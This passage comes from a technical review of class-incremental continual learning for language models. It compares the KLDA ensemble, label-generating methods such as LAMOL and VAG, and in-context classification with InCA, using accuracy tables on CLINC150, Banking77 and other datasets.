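The ensemble also roughly matches joint training with other language models. With Mistral-7B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as BART-base, the ensemble scored 97.13% on CLINC150 (97.60% for joint training), 92.53% on Banking77 (92.50%), 96.00% on DBpedia (95.70%), and 90.02% on HWU (90.43%). Across five models, from three-layer MiniLM to Mistral-7B, the ensemble scored from one point below joint training to two points above it.

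The KLDA ensemble's improvement over sequential fine-tuning is much less certain, because that baseline varies widely. On CLINC150, Momeni and colleagues report 42% for sequential fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues report 15% with BERT, and runs by Kim, Lee and colleagues range from about 5% to 48%. The improvement could be 50 points or 90, depending on the baseline. The ensemble's distance from joint training is a better guide to how much it could still improve.

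### How strong is the joint baseline?

A weak joint baseline would make the gap look closed when it isn't. Momeni and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes through the data and tried several learning rates and batch sizes, but their jointly trained BERT still scored 94.56% on CLINC150, about a point lower than Wu and colleagues' 95.69%. The KLDA ensemble with BERT scored 94.98%, between the two baselines, although the two studies used different test sets.

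In image experiments, the gap between KLDA and joint training can depend heavily on how the joint model is trained. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, trained their joint models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, because they found it more accurate than updating all the weights. In the original KLDA experiments, joint training with the image encoder DINOv2-base scored 87.47% on a dataset of car models, and KLDA 87.45%. In the later *AnaCP* experiments, joint training scored 89.92% and KLDA 86.40%. On CIFAR-100, the gap grew from 1.5 to 4.7 points, almost entirely because joint training improved.

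The KLDA ensemble also falls slightly short of joint training in Kim, Lee and colleagues' tests on text. Across three models and five task sequences, it scored 0.4 to 3.0 points lower in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest deficit was on Banking77 with Llama. On relation extraction, which is usually harder than recognising a customer's intent, the ensemble scored about 94.5% on FewRel and 97% on TACRED, one to two points below joint training.

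These scores need checking, however. Pythia's scores of 93.03% on Banking77, 96.62% on CLINC150 and 94.53% on Topic3 are identical to those in the table above for BART-base on Banking77, CLINC150 and DBpedia. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the models differ and Topic3 is a different dataset from DBpedia, so at least these three scores may not come from new runs.

The FewRel result is also surprising because Zheng and colleagues' linear probe scored only 52% on the features of Pythia-410M before fine-tuning, 42 points below KLDA. KLDA's curved boundaries could explain part of the difference, but a probe trained by gradient descent can also miss much of what the features contain. On the car images, with a weaker encoder called MoCo-v3, Momeni, Xiao and Liu's joint linear probe scored 42%, while LDA, which is also linear, scored 70% on the same features. Repeating the FewRel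 test with LDA, KLDA and a well-tuned probe on identical features would settle what causes the difference.

### Are the text datasets too easy?

Momeni and Liu (2025) conclude in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* that continual learning "is now ready for real-life applications". They argue that low accuracy has held back adoption and that KLDA removes this obstacle.

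The four text datasets are a limited test of that claim. With the KLDA ensemble, MiniLM reached 94.5% on CLINC150, less than three points behind Mistral-7B, despite having only three layers and 384 features. But Zheng and colleagues' probes did well on this dataset even without pre-training, so high accuracy on it doesn't establish that frozen features are good enough for finer distinctions. DBpedia is harder for a small model, with MiniLM scoring 86.8% and BERT 95.4%.

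The model may also have encountered the classes during pre-training. BERT was pre-trained partly on English Wikipedia, which is the source of the DBpedia texts. It did not see the category labels in that form, but it learned from much of the same text. The requests about lost cards and exchange rates also concern subjects that are common on the web.

Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, tested this kind of overlap with images. They started continual learners from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained them on 100 ImageNet classes. For iCaRL, which classifies by nearest class mean, this raised accuracy by 61 points over starting from scratch, compared with 42 points on CIFAR-100 and 38 on a dataset of bird species. The larger gain suggests that overlap can make a method look better than it would on unfamiliar classes, although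 the datasets differ in other ways and the network had seen labels for the overlapping classes, which a language model normally hasn't.

Such overlap helps an ordinary banking assistant, because its customers write about familiar things. It would help less with internal product codes or specialist legal categories. A fair test for those uses would need classes that depend on knowledge the language model lacks, such as terms introduced after pre-training.

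### Should the features keep learning?

KLDA assumes that the frozen features already separate the classes. If they don't, better statistics can't restore the missing information. Momeni and Liu nevertheless argue that a continual learner need not learn new features, for three main reasons:

- Changing the encoder without the old data disrupts the features of old classes.
- Giving each task its own features avoids this, but the same input then has several representations, which they consider unnatural.
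- Adults seem to recognise a new breed of dog by combining features they already know, such as ear shape and fur, and some neuroscience studies find that the brain's representations are stable overall.

If the features are insufficient, they recommend training the language model on a large amount of unlabelled text from the domain before continual learning begins. A bank could do this with financial documents, but it would have to predict which domains it will need.

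The objection to changing the encoder is strongest for methods that store class statistics. If an update shifts the features of "card lost" texts, the stored mean and covariance become outdated, and they can't be recomputed because the old texts are no longer available.

But continued training doesn't have to ruin an encoder's features. Kim, Lee and colleagues froze encoders that had learned eight FewRel tasks in sequence, then briefly retrained only the output layer on each task's data before testing that task. Accuracy was still about 44 points below joint training when the encoder had been trained with plain sequential fine-tuning, but within 0.3 points when it had been trained with L2KD. The retraining used data that a continual learner wouldn't have, so these aren't CIL scores, but they show that an encoder can keep learning without losing the distinctions it learned earlier.

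The comparison with human adults is weaker evidence. It suggests that rich features can be reused, but doesn't show that any particular language model has enough of them.

In *AnaCP*, Momeni, Xiao and Liu call fixed features a "major limitation" of methods like KLDA. Their method adapts the encoder on the first task, then freezes it and adds a layer that changes as classes arrive. They use a formula to calculate this layer's weights from stored statistics. The layer moves the features of each class towards a target near the class mean, with the targets of similar classes shifted apart. They then train a final classifier on feature vectors sampled from the stored Gaussian distributions.

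They tested AnaCP on images with two encoders. DINO-v2 was trained on 142 million images, and MoCo-v3 on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. The table gives CIL accuracies in per cent. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and CUB contains images of bird species.

| Dataset | KLDA, DINO-v2 | AnaCP, DINO-v2 | Joint, DINO-v2 | KLDA, MoCo-v3 | AnaCP, MoCo-v3 | Joint, MoCo-v3 |
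|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.8 | 86.6 | 88.8 | 56.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| CUB | 89.5 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 82.9 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 82.5 |
| Cars | 86.4 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 69.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 |

With the stronger encoder, KLDA nearly matches joint training on birds but trails it by 11 points on ImageNet-R. With the weaker encoder, it trails by 6 to 17 points on every dataset. Adapting the features closes more than half of the gap in most cases. As Momeni and colleagues suggest, language models' features may suit ordinary text better than these encoders' features suit images, but KLDA's accuracy on text should still depend on the encoder.

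Adapting only to the first task can also lower accuracy. In *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder on the first task, froze it, and fitted the classifier with a formula. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, adapting with LoRA raised final accuracy from 84.6% to 90.6%. With 20 tasks, the first of which had only five classes, accuracy with LoRA fell to 3.4%. Small adapter modules reached 89.4% in that setting, and LoRA worked well on ImageNet-R in 20 tasks, so the risk depends on both the method and the data. It could also affect SEQ\*, which adapts a language model to its first task before freezing it.

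A change in the kind of input also causes difficulty. *Source-Free Cross-Domain Continual Learning* (2025) applies KLDA to new, unlabeled domains, where the system must predict the labels itself. KLDA performs poorly there, partly because some predicted labels are wrong and partly because it relies so heavily on the original encoder.

### The gap that joint training leaves

A method that matches joint training in CIL has eliminated the performance lost by learning tasks in sequence. CIL may still be harder than TIL, because a jointly trained model also performs better when it is given the task identity.

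In the two-class example above, LDA misclassifies about 11% of texts even when its means and covariance are exactly right, because the two distributions overlap. If the classes belong to different tasks and every other class is far away, knowing the task identity prevents all these errors. The gap is then about 11 points, even though there is no forgetting and all scores are on a common scale. Since the means and covariance are already exact, more training texts wouldn't help, and closing the gap requires features that separate the classes better.

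Momeni, Xiao and Liu's results on CIFAR-100 follow this pattern. After ten tasks, AnaCP's accuracy averaged 97.4% with the task identity and 92.2% without it. By then, accuracy on the first task with the task identity had fallen only from 98.7% to 98.6%, so forgetting explains almost none of the gap.

On text, this remaining gap depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues' jointly trained BERT had almost no gap on CLINC150 but a large one on WebRED. A frozen model that matched joint training in both settings on WebRED would therefore still misclassify about a quarter of the inputs only because it didn't know the task.

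## Do models that write the label as text avoid the problem?

A generative language model can classify a text by writing the name of its class. For example, the prompt might contain a customer's message followed by "The label:", and the model continues with "card lost". The model's vocabulary is fixed (BART's has 50,265 tokens), so learning a new class adds no weight vector to the output layer.

The classes still compete because the model chooses each token with a softmax over the vocabulary, which has one vector per token. A model that has learned banking classes gives a high probability to a word like "card" after the prompt. When it trains on weather requests, "card" is wrong but still has a high probability, so training lowers its logit and raises the logit of "weather".

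Suppose the first task has the classes "card lost" and "card stolen", and the second has "weather today" and "weather tomorrow". After the second task, a message about a lost card might give these probabilities. (The numbers are invented.)

| Label | First word | Second word, given the first | Whole label |
|---|---|---|---|
| card lost | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| card stolen | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| weather today | 90% | 50% | 45% |
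| weather tomorrow | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The model correctly answers "card lost" when it may write only the names of the first task's classes, as in TIL, but answers with a weather class when it may write any name it has learned, as in CIL.

### How much does writing the label help?

In *Class-Incremental Learning based on Label Generation*, Shao, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of BART-base on each task in turn, with no stored texts. One version had an ordinary output layer, and the other wrote the class name. The table gives their CIL accuracy in per cent after the last task, along with results for LAMOL and VAG, two methods that also write the label. 20News is a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

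| Dataset | Tasks | Output layer | Writes the label | LAMOL | VAG | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 15 | 7.4 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 65.7 | 94.7 |
| Banking77 | 7 | 14.4 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| 20News | 10 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 86.8 |
| FewRel | 8 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 34.7 | 52.3 | 85.1 |
| TACRED | 8 | 11.0 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 46.2 | 70.4 |

A model with an output layer scores about what it would get from the last task alone. Writing the label as text adds 7 to 34 points, but accuracy is still 43 to 66 points below joint training.

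The improvement isn't reliable across studies. Kim, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned models that wrote class names, training them on tasks in sequence. On CLINC150, these models did no better in one set of runs than a model that handles only the last task, but they did much better in another.

A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues (*In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner*, 2024) used LoRA to train Mistral-7B to write labels. After sequential fine-tuning, it scored 51% on CLINC150 split into ten tasks, 28% on Banking77, 39% on DBpedia and 38% on HWU. With joint training, it scored between 90% and 98%.

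Shao and colleagues attribute the benefit to the encoder. They measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in the features, and found that it fell further when they trained an output layer. They take the fall as a sign that the features are collapsing and becoming less useful for future classes. But Zheng and colleagues probed sequentially trained models and found that the features still separated the classes of CLINC150 well, so collapse may not be the main cause there.

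Other explanations are possible. The vectors for words such as "card" already carry meaning from pre-training, whereas a new output layer starts with none. Shao and colleagues also use a separate sentence-embedding model to match whatever the model writes to the most similar class name, so an answer doesn't have to be exact.

### LAMOL: a model that writes its own replay data

A generative model can also produce training examples. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) used this ability to replay old tasks without storing any texts. They formatted every example as a context, a question and an answer. They trained the smallest GPT-2 jointly to write the answer from the context and question, and to write all three parts from only a special starting token.

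Before each new task, the model generates examples of the old tasks, equal in number to a fixed fraction of the new task's data, usually 20%. It then trains on the new and generated examples together.

With a single starting token for all tasks, the oldest tasks soon almost disappear from the replay data. If the amount of replay data is 1% of the new task's data, the first task makes up about 1% of the training data during the second task and 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a separate starting token for each task, so that every old task gets an equal share of the replay data.

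On five very different tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating English into database queries, LAMOL averaged 74.3% with separate tokens, compared with 51.5% for plain fine-tuning and 76.6% for joint training. Replaying real examples equal to 5% of the new data averaged 74.5%, about the same as replaying generated examples equal to 20%. The generated examples did slightly better when the tasks came in the opposite order.

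These results don't measure CIL, because each input includes a question that reveals the task, so the model never has to infer which kind of answer to give. For example, a film review comes with the question of whether it is negative or positive, and a database request comes with a question about translating English into SQL.

Shao and colleagues removed this cue by asking the same question, such as "What's the category of this text?", in every task of a dataset. LAMOL then scored 43% on CLINC150. They did not test it on CLINC150 with a different question for each task, so the experiment doesn't show how many points the cue adds. Moving from five dissimilar tasks to 150 similar classes also makes the problem harder in other ways.

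One likely difficulty is the small amount of replay. Each of the 15 CLINC150 tasks has 1,000 training texts, so a 20% replay fraction gives 200 generated texts. During the last task, these cover the 140 classes of the 14 old tasks, or about 1.4 texts per class. Separate starting tokens matter more when many tasks share the replay. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-410M, separate tokens helped on CLINC150 and raised accuracy from 48% to 57% on Banking77, but lowered it from 33% to 29% on TACRED.

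The quality of the generated texts also matters. Sun and colleagues found examples that didn't match their starting token, such as a film review produced with the token for database queries. *Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning* (2022) gives this mismatch as a reason LAMOL falls short of joint training. In CIL, a text about a lost card with the label "balance" would be more damaging, because the model would train on a wrong answer. Momeni and Liu add that the generator also learns in sequence, so it can forget how to produce old examples.

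### VAG: leaving the old label words out of the loss

VAG, Shao and colleagues' method, computes the training softmax over only the tokens in the current task's class names. While the model learns "weather today" and "weather tomorrow", the word "card" has no term in the loss, so training doesn't lower its score. This is the generative version of leaving old classes out of the loss. At test time, the model can write any token.

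VAG also replays class names. It makes an input by adding a few related words to an old class name, then trains the model to generate the original name from it. For example, the input "lost my bank card" might have the label "card lost". These inputs amount to 10% of the new task's data and require no stored texts.

VAG reaches 66% on CLINC150, compared with 38% for plain label generation. Without the restricted vocabulary, the model is strongly biased towards the latest classes. Replaying names adds relatively little once the vocabulary is restricted, possibly because the loss for a replayed name also covers only the words of that name's own task. Training therefore never directly teaches the model to score "card" above "weather" on a banking message.

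The protection is weaker when class names share words. Many Banking77 classes have "card" in their names, so training on a new task can still change the model's score for a word in old class names. This may be why VAG's lead over ACM, the best earlier generative method in the comparison, is half a point on Banking77 but 17 points on CLINC150.

VAG loses most of its advantage as more old texts are stored. With one stored text per class on average, VAG scored 72% on CLINC150, compared with 56% for plain replay with an output layer. With five per class, both scored 85%. For these stored texts, Shao and colleagues used the ordinary loss over the whole vocabulary, which does compare old label words with new ones.

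### Prompts that reveal the task

Many continual-learning tests for large language models include a task description in the prompt. If the prompt for a news article lists "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech" as the options, the model doesn't have to consider the rating classes it learned from Amazon reviews. The list narrows the choice of classes, much as the task identity does in TIL.

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes its test as one where the model isn't given the task identity of an input. The paper's method, O-LoRA, trains a new LoRA module for each task and penalises overlap between its directions and those of earlier modules. It adds all the modules together, so it doesn't need the task identity to select one.

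But every input comes with an instruction and a list of the task's possible labels. Topic datasets use the question "What is the topic of the following paragraph?" and review datasets use one about sentiment. The main sequence contains AG News (4 classes), Amazon (5), DBpedia (14) and Yahoo (10). Random guessing among the listed labels would average 15.5% accuracy, compared with 3% among all 33 classes.

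On this sequence, O-LoRA with LLaMA-7B averaged 76.1%, one point below joint training. The result shows that the model kept its ability to choose within each list, but gives little evidence about whether it could choose among all the classes without a list.

A model may also ignore a cue in the prompt. On a longer sequence of 15 datasets, sequential fine-tuning of T5-large averaged 7.4% accuracy. Guessing from the options would average more than 30%, because about half of these datasets have only two classes. If the fine-tuned model saw the same instructions, it was often writing answers that weren't among the options.

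The 15-dataset sequence comes from *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023). Their method learns a soft prompt (a set of trainable vectors) for each task and joins it to the earlier ones, while the language model stays frozen. It needs the task identity at test time to choose the right set of prompts, so Zheng and colleagues include it only in their TIL comparisons. It averaged 77.9% on the 15 datasets and O-LoRA averaged 69.6%, but the two methods received different kinds of help in identifying the task.

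*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of eight datasets that include code completion, arithmetic and text in several languages. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), each dataset has its own prompt, and most classification answers must match the reference exactly. Even without these prompts, a model could easily tell Python code from German text. TRACE therefore tests whether a model keeps different skills, and the paper reports large losses in general ability and in following instructions. It doesn't test whether a model can separate similar classes that it learned at different times.

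Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) tests on TRACE and the 15 datasets. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026), which also trains a soft prompt for each task, states that its setting is task-incremental.

Including the task in the prompt is realistic for a general assistant, since someone who wants to know whether a review is positive will usually ask that. It is less realistic for the banking app, where the customer just writes a message. Researchers could measure the effect of this cue by testing one trained model twice on the same texts, first listing only the classes from the right task in the prompt and then every class the model has learned.

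### Putting every class in the prompt

A model can also learn new classes without being trained on them. With *in-context learning*, the developer puts a few examples or a description of each class in the prompt, and the model uses them to classify new text. The developer adds a class by adding to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, so new classes can't overwrite old ones. The model can also compare all the classes directly because they are in the same prompt.

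However, the prompt grows with every class. With 20 examples per class, every CLINC150 prompt would contain 3,000 texts. Summaries are shorter, but at 256 tokens per class they could still take up 38,400 tokens, more than Mistral-7B's limit of about 32,000.

Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues found that accuracy can suffer even when everything fits. Their system, InCA, therefore shortlists a few classes before asking the language model to choose. It learns each class as follows:

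1. The language model writes tags for each training text, such as "paycheck deposit", and adds related terms such as "payroll processing".
2. A small sentence-embedding model turns each tag into a vector. InCA stores the average vector for the class and updates a covariance matrix shared by all classes, much as LDA does.
3. The language model writes a summary of the class from 20 training texts.

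For a new message, InCA generates tags in the same way and measures their average Mahalanobis distance to each class. It then puts the summaries of the closest classes in the prompt, and the language model picks one of those classes. A shortlist of at most three classes was enough on every dataset. InCA computes the shortlist from the message alone, and the shortlist can include classes from different tasks, so it doesn't reveal the task identity. But if the right class isn't on the shortlist, the language model can't choose it.

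The table compares InCA with putting every class summary in the prompt. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | CLINC150 | Banking77 | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all summaries | 86.9 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Mistral-7B, InCA | 94.4 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, all summaries | 83.7 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, InCA | 95.7 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all summaries | 93.9 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
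| Gemini 1.5 Flash, InCA | 95.3 | 86.2 | 91.6 | 89.2 |

The shortlist helps every model on every dataset. For Mistral and Llama, some of the difference may come from the lower numerical precision that Momeni and colleagues used for the long prompts to save memory. Gemini scores less than three points lower with the full list than with the shortlist on three datasets, but 12 points lower on DBpedia.

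InCA also scores far above the methods that keep training the model, including VAG. Part of that lead comes from InCA's use of Mistral, a much larger language model. VAG ran on BART and LAMOL on GPT-2 because their code didn't work with Mistral.

With the same Mistral model, the KLDA ensemble scored 3 to 12 points higher than InCA on these datasets, so asking the language model to make the final choice doesn't improve on good class statistics when there is plenty of training data. But InCA needs only the text a model produces, whereas KLDA needs the model's internal features, which the provider of a commercial model may not offer. With ten examples per class, InCA also kept nearly all of its accuracy and beat joint fine-tuning.

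### Can tasks interfere within one prompt?

Old examples remain in the prompt, but a model may still use them badly. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, studied prompts that contain examples of several tasks in a row. They analysed a simplified attention layer that predicts a number from the examples it has seen. In the simplest case, with many examples per task, its prediction for task t has an error of:

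‖ (w(1) + … + w(t)) / t − w(t) ‖²

Here w(t) is the rule that links inputs to answers in task t. The layer in effect averages the rules of all the tasks so far. If the right answer is 2x in the first task and 4x in the second, the layer predicts 3x during the second task, and also when a first-task question comes at the end. More examples of each task don't help, because the average stays the same. The error is small only if the tasks have similar rules.

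Li and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a real language model, on two tasks. The prompt contained examples of film reviews with a positive or negative label (SST-2), followed by examples of news articles with one of four topics (AG News). These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Examples per task | News alone | News after reviews | Reviews alone | Reviews, with news in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
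| 1 | 73.6 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| 19 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 92.2 | 53.6 |

The reviews in the prompt lower accuracy on news at first, but the effect disappears with 19 examples. The drop in accuracy on reviews, the first task, is larger and lasts longer. Accuracy there falls to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two labels. The model might be choosing the wrong sentiment or writing news topics instead, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Only writing news topics would resemble the recency bias of a model trained in sequence.

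The experiment uses two tasks with different instructions and only six labels. InCA and the long prompts it is compared with present all the classes as options for a single question, so the model doesn't have to switch between tasks. The results suggest caution about mixing tasks in one prompt, but they don't show how accurately a model will choose from a long list of classes.

### Which results apply to current models?

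The CIL results for LAMOL and VAG come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The largest models trained in sequence in these studies had about seven billion. Because of the softmax loss, training also lowers the logits of old label words in larger models, but the effect on accuracy could differ.

The in-context results come from larger models, but none newer than 2024. There seem to be no published tests of the leading 2026 models on a growing list of classes such as CLINC150's. Gemini's small losses on three of the four datasets suggest that stronger models may perform well with 150 labels in one prompt. Its loss on DBpedia suggests that the kind of class matters as well as the number of classes.

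Results on old public datasets may also overstate what a new model can learn from a prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built TRACE partly because models might already have seen the existing benchmarks during instruction tuning. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so a model could recognise its classes without learning them from the summaries. Adding a bank's internal product codes to the prompt a few at a time would be a better test.
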